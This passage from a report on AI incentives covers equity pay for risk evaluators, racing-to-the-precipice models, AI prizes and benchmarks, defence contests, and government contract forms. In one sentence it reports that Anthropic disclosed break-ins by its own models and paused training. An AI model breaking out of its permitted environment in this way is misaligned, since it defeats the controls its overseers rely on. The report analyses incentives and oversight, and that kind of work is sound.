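The sums are large enough to matter even to a very rich person. Each tranche is about 1 per cent of Tesla, or $20 billion when the company is worth $2 trillion. With the probabilities in the *pB* − *aL* example, someone who stood to gain $20 billion would choose the careful path only if an accident would cost them more than $150 billion. An executive who already owned 15 per cent of a $2 trillion company would lose that much if the share price halved. Musk's earned shares also vest only after seven and a half to ten years, by which time many hidden faults would have come to light.

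Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, opposed the award, calling it "excessively dilutive", meaning that the new shares would reduce everyone else's portion of the company too much.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has absorbed xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, and has given him two awards of its own. In January 2026 it promised him 1 billion shares if it establishes a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants" and passes 15 levels of market value, the highest at $7.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). In March it added 302.1 million shares, which replaced an earlier xAI award. These depend on SpaceX completing "non-Earth-based data centers" and reaching a market value of up to $6.6 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. The data centres would have a capacity of 100 terawatts, nearly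 30 times the world's average electricity consumption.

| Award to Musk | Shares | Operational trigger | Highest market value required | Safety standard among the triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025 | 423.7 million | Vehicles, driving subscriptions, robots, robotaxis and profit | $8.5 trillion | None |
| SpaceX, January 2026 | 1 billion | A Mars colony of 1 million people | $7.5 trillion | None reported |
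| SpaceX, March 2026 | 302.1 million | Data centres in space | $6.6 trillion | None reported |

The second SpaceX award is the most closely connected with AI, but its operational condition is computing capacity. It would reward Musk for data centres in space even if Grok fell behind every rival. Both SpaceX goals are also so distant that they probably have little effect on decisions this year. A reward influences a decision only if the decision noticeably changes the chance of receiving it, and releasing a chatbot a month early would barely affect when a city on Mars is built.

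### Shares as a bonus for capability

A researcher whose contract never mentions capability can still gain a lot from it through shares. Anthropic's valuation went from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Shares worth $500,000 in March would have been worth about $1.5 million in September and $2.8 million in November. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the 2026 listing, they would have been worth about $12 million. (The true figures are somewhat lower, because Anthropic issued new shares along the way.)

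Suppose this employee's company launches a model in November 2025 that persuades investors the company is worth 5 per cent more. The valuation rises by $17.5 billion and the employee's holding by about $140,000, which could equal several months' salary. If a rival releases an equally good model first, investors may not raise the valuation, and the employee would then gain nothing. The shares therefore give employees a reason to launch before rivals, as a bonus with a deadline would.

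Nobody can say how much of an actual rise in a lab's valuation came from one model. Anthropic's valuation in November 2025 also followed large deals with Nvidia and Microsoft, and investors were paying more for AI companies in general. Investors seem to respond to how a lab's models compare with its rivals'. thezvi reports that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent in response to its disappointing third-quarter sales in 2026, and thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known that its models were struggling against competitors. A 4 per cent fall would take $200,000 off a $5 million holding.

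Options can reward risk more strongly than shares do. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its executives options to buy shares at $17.66. An executive who held 100,000 of these when the share price was $20 could exercise them for a profit of $234,000. A 10 per cent rise in the share price would increase that profit to $434,000. A fall of either 20 or 80 per cent would reduce it to zero, so the options give the executive no more reason to avoid the larger fall than the smaller one. This effect fades as the share price rises. At $83 a share, a 10 per cent rise increases the profit by about 13 per cent, and the options behave much like ordinary shares.

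### Do shares bias judgement about risk?

Share-based pay is most worrying for risk evaluators, who test whether a model is safe to train further or release. Suppose an evaluator holds $5 million of shares and is deciding whether to recommend three more weeks of testing. The delay would lower the share price by 1 per cent, costing the evaluator $50,000. A serious accident would lower it by 30 per cent, costing the evaluator $1.5 million. The evaluator gains financially from the delay only if it cuts the chance of an accident by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

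A smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay for society. If an accident harmed outsiders as much as it harmed shareholders, cutting the chance of an accident by more than about 1.7 percentage points would be enough. An evaluator who thought only about money would make the wrong recommendation for any cut between that threshold and their own higher one. The gap between the thresholds grows with the harm to outsiders, because the evaluator can never lose more than $5 million, however bad the accident. It also grows if a delay mostly sends customers to a rival, since shareholders then lose sales but society loses very little.

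Few evaluators would deliberately make this calculation. They are more likely to start seeing less risk when approval pays better, as Cole and colleagues' loan officers did. Those officers had known their pay scheme only briefly, whereas an evaluator may have spent years watching their holding grow.

But the same shares also give staff a strong reason to avoid accidents. In the example, the evaluator would lose 30 times as much from an accident as from the delay, whereas someone with a cash bonus for the launch would lose nothing from an accident after it was paid. Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 is mild evidence for this. It disclosed break-ins by its models and paused some training while its employees' RSUs still depended on a listing that bad publicity might have delayed. It may also have feared that hiding the break-ins would hurt the listing more than disclosing them.

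One person's work usually has very little effect on the share price. Someone with $5 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns one part in 300,000. If their extra effort adds $30 million to the company's value, their shares rise by $100. Shares therefore give an ordinary engineer little reason to work faster, and probably do more to keep staff from leaving.

This argument doesn't apply to people who can stop a launch. An evaluator with a veto and $5 million of shares would gain $250,000 by approving a single launch that raised the company's value by 5 per cent. So the case for bias is much stronger for a few dozen evaluators and executives than for thousands of other staff.

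Much also depends on how soon people can sell their shares. Executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, for example, took out large sums before their banks collapsed. In 2025 Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their shares back to the company, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. After the 2026 listing, employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Founders have to wait longer because the first period in the prospectus's schedule doesn't include them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

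For later sales, most Anthropic employees must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. This is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also affects anyone who discovers a danger. They can't quickly sell their shares before raising the alarm, so they lose money if the alarm lowers the share price. But keeping quiet until they can sell avoids that loss only if the problem stays hidden for two months.

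Some Anthropic staff have promised shares to charity, which should weaken the motive of personal gain but may not remove the bias. An employee who has pledged $5 million to malaria prevention could feel worse about a fall in the share price than one who had planned to buy a house. According to thezvi, employees' votes on certain special matters are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The people who can overrule the trust therefore include many who want the share price to rise, for themselves or for a cause.

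### Paying evaluators in cash

In his 2024 essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl observed that nearly all staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, including those who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. These evaluators therefore risk losing large sums if they warn that a model is unsafe. Scholl proposed paying them in cash to remove this conflict of interest.

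A lab could easily afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of shares. Replacing $1.5 million a year of shares for each of 50 evaluators would cost $75 million a year, which is less than ten hours' worth of what Anthropic has committed to pay over 12 months. Evaluators might be harder to persuade, because someone who took $500,000 in cash instead of Anthropic shares in March 2025 would have missed a gain of more than $11 million by the time of the listing. A lab would have to offer a lot of extra cash to make up for the chance of such a gain, or it might lose its best evaluators to teams that still received shares.

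Paying evaluators in cash, as Scholl proposes, would remove their financial reason to fear an accident as well as their financial reason to want a launch. Their caution would have to come from professional pride and concern for safety. This is probably a good trade if evaluators already care about safety, as many people who choose the job do, but a worse one if they are careless.

The proposal leaves other pressures in place. An evaluator paid in cash still depends on the lab for a job and a reference, works beside colleagues whose shares lose value when a launch is delayed, and may hold shares from an earlier role. The evaluator also only makes a recommendation to executives, who usually make the final decision and have much more money at stake. A lab could reduce this last problem by letting evaluators block a launch on their own, or by publishing their recommendations.

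Severance terms can protect people who oppose company decisions, though the known terms cover executives. If Anthropic dismisses either of the Amodeis without cause, that person receives two years' salary and another year of vesting on time-based awards, according to Financial Express. Either would therefore lose less money if dismissed for stopping a launch against the board's wishes. An evaluator with similar protection could oppose a launch without risking a year's shares.

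Anthropic already applies part of Scholl's idea at the top of the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Inside pay packages of 3 Indian-origin executives*. But from 2027 outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares and $100,000 in cash, plus any committee fees. A trustee with no stake in the share price would be choosing directors who receive about three-quarters of their basic pay in shares.

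Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. He was a researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

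Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he hasn't given up all financial interest in the industry. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force labs to do so later. His resignation shows that unvested shares don't always keep a worried employee in place, but he had been in the job only four months and hasn't said how much he gave up. A colleague three years into a four-year grant, with a large final instalment to come, could lose millions of dollars by resigning, and anyone who stays silent for that reason is unlikely to tell a reporter.

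## Which capabilities do prizes encourage?

Most AI prizes encourage small teams to build cheap, openly published systems, often on top of models released by large companies. The prizes are far too small to fund a leading model, but the tests that sponsors write can influence what the leading labs work on. Two American defence contests offered much more money for capabilities that could also be used to cause serious harm.

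A prize moves the risk of failure from the sponsor to the entrants. Suppose a sponsor wants a program that can check building plans for errors. It could pay one firm $1 million to try, but might get nothing. If it offers a $1 million prize instead, 20 teams might each spend $100,000 of their own money, and the sponsor pays only if one succeeds. Even if one does, the other 19 will have spent $1.9 million on losing entries, some of which repeated each other's work. Teams that can't afford to lose $100,000 will stay away.

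### How much rivals spend

In the standard economic model of a contest, a team's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If a team spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, it expects to gain *V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*, where *V* is the prize. The team keeps spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. When *n* equal rivals all reason this way, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so:

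total spending = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

If two teams compete for a $10 million prize, each spends $2.5 million, for a total of $5 million, or half the prize. If ten teams compete, each spends $900,000, but the total rises to $9 million, or nine tenths of the prize.

Total spending also depends on how reliably spending decides the winner. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula in which a parameter τ represents this reliability. In the example above, τ equals 1. If τ is 1.5, two rivals spend three quarters of the prize between them instead of half. If it is 2 or more, they spend all of it and expect no profit. A hidden test that nearly always picks the best system should therefore draw more effort than a jury whose choice is hard to predict.

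In this model, doubling the prize doubles the spending, but *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that this isn't true of every contest. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, entrants spend a small share of a small prize and a larger share of a big one. AI development may be closer to this case, because skilled researchers and chips are scarce.

### Getting ahead by cutting safety

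A team can also improve its chance of winning by skipping safety work, which saves money as well as time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in a race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

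A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The paper calls *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table uses the paper's formulas with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, which makes the largest possible lead in capability worth twice as much as giving up all safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
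|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger because a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, but a small advantage over its rivals is still worth having.

Information about capability increases the danger in two ways. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams also increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. If μ is 10, for example, moving from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to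 win against four others than against one.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't estimate any real danger, but they do suggest how a sponsor's rules could matter. A winner-takes-all prize widens the gap between winning and losing, much as a higher *e* does, while splitting the money among several teams narrows it. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving *e* cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to a related proposal, in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

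Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams develop AI over many rounds, and careful teams pay more and move more slowly. The paper finds that the case for safety depends on how far away the goal is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also study a race that unfolds over time, and reach a more hopeful conclusion about information. In their model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 2 per cent but carry a 3 per cent risk of disaster, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too. Neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain if each can see immediately when the other has stopped, but both may continue until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly.

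Trust also matters, because neither firm stops if each strongly suspects that the other never will. When trust is moderate, faster news can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about each other's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh consider whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped. The leaderboard of a typical AI contest provides only the first kind of information. A team can see that a rival is two points behind, but not whether that rival has paused to run safety tests.

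Some experimental evidence suggests that people cut safety when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more straight away, but built up a risk of loss. The experiment traced unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. However, participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show whether they would have endangered other people.

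Some philosophers think racing to AGI is not worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country or company that races overestimates what it would gain from winning and makes its opponents more likely to race too. A prize may likewise make teams more likely to race when they would otherwise have worked at their own pace.

### Five contests

Actual AI contests differ widely in what they offer and how an entrant earns it.

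| Contest | What it offers | What an entrant must do | Outcome to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2026 | $2 million, including $700,000 for a perfect score on puzzle games | Score well on hidden puzzles or games, or write a winning paper | First milestone prizes awarded, with final results due in December 2026 |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize | $10 million, including a $5 million grand prize | Solve hidden problems, and reach gold-medal standard for the grand prize | More than $2.5 million awarded in 2026 |
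| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | Find and repair flaws in software | Ended in August 2025 with a top prize of $4 million |
| Pentagon drone swarm challenge | Up to $100 million | Pass successive stages of testing | Unclear who, if anyone, has won |
| South Korea's national AI model project | Chips, data and help with hiring | Survive a review about every six months | Three teams left after the August 2026 review |

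### What the ARC Prize rules reward

ARC Prize tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In the older version of its benchmark, an entrant sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games with no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the first eligible program to score 100 per cent wins $700,000, and the money rolls over to the next year if nobody does.

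ARC Prize entrants must publish their code before they receive an official score on the hidden tests. Their programs must also run without internet access, which ARC Prize says rules out using commercial systems such as GPT or Claude. Limits on computing power keep teams from winning by spending more on chips during the test.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the best scored 24 per cent on the grid puzzles, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Outside the contest, Poetiq built software around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that scored 54 per cent at $31 per puzzle. Poetiq's system cost 155 times as much to run for little more than twice the score, although the two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles. The contest's computing limit directed entrants towards efficiency. One prize-winning paper described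 a network with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that solved 45 per cent of the original ARC puzzles. Leading models have many thousands of times as many parameters.

The open-source condition spread methods quickly between teams. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the previous year's winning entry, which was also available to its rivals. Teams also use open models from large companies. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the first milestone winner in 2026, Tufa Labs, ran Alibaba's Qwen, and that the next two ran Google's Gemma. Tufa Labs said its gains came from better underlying models and the ability to use images, and that its hand-built tools made the results worse. The results of a prize for small teams can therefore depend heavily on money that companies spend for other reasons.

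Hidden tests stop entrants from memorising answers, but entrants still know what kind of question to expect. Chollet and colleagues noticed that another Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, described the numbers in a puzzle by the colours ARC uses for them, although the testers had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They infer that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, and that such training now helps models solve the hidden puzzles, which closely resemble the public ones. They couldn't tell whether Google had trained the model on this material on purpose, or how much it had raised the score.

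A similar doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a researcher's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat its predecessor by a much smaller margin, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This suggests that Anthropic did some training towards the format, though one small private test can't prove it.

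OpenAI disputed how ARC Prize ran the test because the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The model's overall score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that software designed for the benchmark is not.

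Whether a developer receives a capability payment could depend on contract details such as the test setup. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning. If an investor had promised OpenAI $1 billion for a score of 80 per cent, the choice of setup would have decided whether the company received it.

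ARC Prize has also dropped the fixed target for its older grand prize. The target was 85 per cent on the grid puzzles, and nobody reached it in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize will go to the top score in 2026, whatever it is, because that is the contest's last year, so entrants now only have to beat the other teams.

### Gold medals in mathematics

The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. Its $5 million grand prize is for the first AI model that performs as well as a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model must do this in a competition the organisers have approved.

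Smaller prizes reward progress along the way. In its 2024 round, the AIMO Prize set aside about $254,000 for the five best teams and promised the rest of a $1.048 million fund to the first team that solved at least 47 of 50 problems on both a public and a hidden set. Winners had to publish their code, data and model. Numina came first among 1,161 teams and received $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. By 2026 the contest had more than 4,000 teams, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026).

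In July 2025 both Google and OpenAI said their models had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six Olympiad problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). They did this outside the prize's own competitions and kept their models private, so they didn't qualify for the $5 million. The companies didn't need the prize to produce this capability, but it can still pay for a system of that standard that anyone can inspect and run, which they had not supplied.

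### Can a prize move a frontier lab?

These prizes are a tiny incentive to build a leading model. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill averaged about $2 million an hour in the first half of 2026. ARC Prize's entire 2026 fund would have covered roughly one hour of that bill, and the entire AIMO Prize roughly five hours.

The open-source condition makes the prizes even less attractive to a large lab. A lab that could earn $50 million by keeping a new training method secret would lose far more by publishing it than it could gain from a $700,000 prize. A graduate student with no product to sell gives up little by publishing, and gains a reputation as well as the money. So the condition favors small teams, even though the rules don't exclude large ones.

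Money doesn't fully explain why small teams enter either. In 2025, ARC Prize paid $50,000 to the five teams with the highest scores, or about $34 for each team that took part. The teams submitted 15,154 entries. If each entry took one hour and an hour was worth $30, their work was worth about $455,000, nine times the money paid out for scores. The unclaimed grand prize and the separate paper awards must have attracted some of the teams, but the contest formula, which assumes that entrants care only about the prize, probably underestimates how much effort a small prize can draw.

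The prizes influence large labs more through their tests than through their money. Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores with their new models in 2025, although none could expect to win the prize that way. A good score may attract customers and investors. If it raised the value of a $1 trillion lab by 0.001 per cent, the owners would gain $10 million, as much as the AIMO fund.

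Progress on these tests has been fast. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup. It is unclear how much of this gain came from labs aiming at the test, because their models were also improving at many other tests. But a sponsor with $2 million can get the richest AI companies to report their scores on a skill it chooses, and to argue over the results. A sponsor that chose a more dangerous skill might get the same attention.

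### South Korea's elimination contest

The South Korean government has used a contest to choose who gets public support for building national AI models. In August 2025 it selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to drop one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The government helps the teams in advance, unlike the sponsor of an ordinary prize, so it bears part of the cost of teams that fail.

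At the first review, in January 2026, the science ministry removed two teams instead of one. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG led with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. The ministry removed Naver Cloud because it judged the company's model insufficiently original. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the evaluators had considered Naver's explanation. The ministry then opened an extra round of applications to fill the vacant place and chose Motif Technologies.

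Motif was eliminated in August despite an unusually high score on a leading benchmark. The ministry gave benchmarks 40 points, expert judgement 35 and users' opinions 25, and Motif narrowly lost on the combined score, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). This weighting makes it less profitable to train a model specifically for the benchmarks, because even a perfect benchmark score earns only 40 of the 100 points. It also makes the result harder to predict and easier to dispute. The originality rule discourages another shortcut, reusing parts of someone else's model, which ARC Prize's winners do.

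When reviews eliminate teams, a team that expects to finish last in the next one has little to lose by trying an untested method, like the lab in the earlier example that would miss its payment if it played safe. A team that falls far behind may instead give up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) examines this discouragement effect in multi-round contests between two rivals and finds that their total effort is always less than the value of the prize.

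A contest that ranks teams only against each other can also keep producing winners while all of them fall further behind foreign labs. Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the project on the day it announced the August results, because it judged that Korean models were far behind the world's best.

### Prizes for skills that can also do harm

A program that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, a competition to build systems that find and fix such flaws automatically. In the final, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had found 54 of the 70 inserted flaws and repaired 43, and had also found 18 real flaws already in the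 software. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group of university and industry researchers, won the $4 million first prize.

The contest favoured defence by awarding more points for a working repair than for finding a fault. This gave Team Atlanta good reason to work on repairs, which are of little use to attackers. But a system usually has to find a fault before it can fix it, so the contest also rewarded a skill that attackers can use. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, which lets a hospital or charity with no security budget check its own software. It also gives criminals the same tool, and nobody can withdraw it. Whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly defenders install repairs.

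In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a contest for software to control swarms of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) asks for a system that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into actions by many machines. The Pentagon wants the system for the battlefield, though it could also search for survivors after a flood.

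The Pentagon's drone swarming contest is closer to a series of milestone payments than to an ordinary prize. The training company AI CERTs reports that applications closed after 12 days and that the organisers chose several entrants for stages spread over about six months. The first stages concern software and later ones involve live tests, according to The Defense Post's *Elon Musk Firms Enter Secret Pentagon Challenge for Voice-Based Drone Swarming Tech*. An entrant that fails a stage can't win any more money, so a team that doubts its system's reliability has a reason to keep those doubts to itself until the next test.

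This contest attracted large AI companies. Musk's SpaceX and xAI entered, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined two defence firms to help turn spoken commands into instructions. Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The full $100 million would cover about two days of Anthropic's computing bill, so the companies may have been more interested in the military work that could follow than in the prize.

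Google withdrew on 11 February, although its entry had been successful. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A company can act on its doubts more easily in a contest than under a signed contract, because an entrant that leaves early loses only its chance of winning and what it has already spent, while a firm that abandons a contract might have to pay damages.

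But one company's withdrawal does little to slow the work. In the standard contest model, when one of ten equal rivals leaves, the other nine each spend more, and total spending falls only from 90 to 89 per cent of the prize's value. The remaining rivals also have the fewest objections to building the system.

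## How do governments pay for AI development?

Entrants in a prize contest, such as the Pentagon's drone-swarm challenge, pay for their own work. Under a procurement contract, the government can cover some or all of the cost. The type of contract determines who loses money if the work runs late and who saves money if testing is cut.

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an AI system that ranks incoming reports so that analysts read the urgent ones first. A firm expects to spend $10 million building it, including $1 million for final tests of how often the system puts an urgent report at the bottom of the list. The work might run six months late, which would add $3 million.

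Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays the firm's permitted costs plus a fee, here $700,000. The agency would therefore pay the whole cost of the delay. The firm earns the same fee with or without the final tests, so it gains little by skipping them. But skipping them would save the agency $1 million, so an agency short of money may want fewer tests.

Under a fixed-price contract for $11 million, the firm expects a profit of $1 million. The delay would leave it with a loss of $2 million, while skipping the final tests would raise its profit to $2 million. The agency can refuse to accept a system that doesn't work, but only if it knows what to check.

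Some US agencies can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. The Pentagon uses them for prototypes, often with companies that don't normally work for the military. The two sides negotiate the terms, and the agency usually pays when the firm reaches agreed milestones. For example, it might pay $2 million for a design, $3 million for a working prototype, $3 million for reaching an agreed accuracy on old reports and $3 million for a trial with analysts. If the firm is late, it bears the extra cost and waits longer for its money. It also has an incentive to skip any test that isn't tied to a payment. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can often award a production contract without a new competition. If that contract might be worth $100 million, the firm has a much stronger reason to make the prototype look successful.

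With an award fee, the agency reimburses the firm's costs, and officials judge how much of an additional sum the firm has earned. They can reward careful testing, which is hard to capture in a formula, but may reward speed instead if they want the system quickly. An incentive fee is calculated with a formula based on costs. If the firm bears 20 per cent of any overrun and keeps 20 per cent of any saving, a delay that adds $3 million to costs would reduce its $700,000 fee by $600,000, and skipping final tests to save $1 million would raise the fee by $200,000.

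| Contract form | Who pays for the $3 million delay | What the firm gains by skipping $1 million of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement with a fixed fee | The agency | Nothing directly |
| Fixed price | The firm | $1 million |
| Milestone payments | The firm, which also waits longer for its money | Up to $1 million, if no milestone requires the tests |
| Award fee | The agency, which may reduce the fee | Nothing, unless officials reward early delivery |
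| Incentive fee | The agency pays $2.4 million and the firm $600,000 | $200,000 |

### Simple and uncertain work

Buyers tend to use fixed-price contracts for simple work and cost-reimbursement contracts for complex work. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explain this pattern with a model inspired by private construction. A fixed price gives the contractor a strong reason to control costs, but the two sides must renegotiate whenever the plan changes. The buyer can avoid some changes by paying for a more detailed design at the start, but this is harder for complex projects.

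Suppose a fixed price saves the agency $1 million, but each change costs $300,000 more to negotiate than it would under cost-reimbursement. The fixed price is then cheaper overall only if there are three changes or fewer. An agency buying copies of a finished translation program can expect few changes. The system for ranking reports might need a dozen, because analysts will discover what they want from it only by using it.

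Changing a contract can be expensive even when the work is routine. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that adapting highway paving contracts cost between 7.5 and 14 per cent of the winning bid.

In a 1999 version of their paper, Bajari and Tadelis also found that buyers prefer cost-reimbursement when finishing quickly is more valuable. An agency in a hurry may therefore choose cost-reimbursement, under which it pays for any delay. The theory covers costs to the buyer and the contractor, so a government can't use it to determine which form of contract is safest for everyone else.

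### Award fees for late and expensive weapons

The Pentagon has used award fees for some of its largest weapons programmes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied a random sample of 93 contracts with award or incentive fees that were active between 1999 and 2003. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) estimates that the Pentagon paid about $8 billion in award fees on such contracts, regardless of how the programmes turned out. The median contractor received 90 per cent of the available award fee.

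The main contractor for the F/A-22 fighter received 91 per cent of its available award fee, or $849 million, although development cost 47 per cent more than planned. The development cost of a group of missile-warning satellites almost doubled, and the main contractor still received 74 per cent of its available fee.

One reason was that officials often judged things other than results. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management, which included how well the contractor responded to officials and whether its paperwork was on time. On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials also gave contractors another chance in a later period to earn fees they had missed. GAO put the total of these fees at $669 million.

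Officials believed the fees had improved performance on 77 per cent of the contracts. For award fees, they often cited as evidence that the contractor's managers had become more attentive, even when the programme fell short of its goals. The Pentagon had no data to test this belief and didn't track how much it paid in fees.

Incentive fees followed results more closely because a formula reduced them automatically, but they didn't reliably control costs. About half of the 27 contracts with only incentive fees exceeded their target price or looked likely to. After the attacks of September 2001, the Army also offered incentive fees for meeting milestones, to speed up the destruction of chemical weapons. The contractor missed the third of four milestones, and the programme ran more than a year late. The Pentagon said the cause was a technical difficulty that no contract wording could have overcome.

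Officials saved $42 million on the Patriot missile by using cost data from an earlier production contract. This fits Bajari and Tadelis's theory, since the work had become more predictable.

Two missile-defence contracts tied fees to a weapon's performance. One was for the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles. Its contractor had received 95 per cent of the available award fee despite rising costs and delays. In 2002 the Pentagon rewrote the terms so that $73.6 million depended on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and received none of that money.

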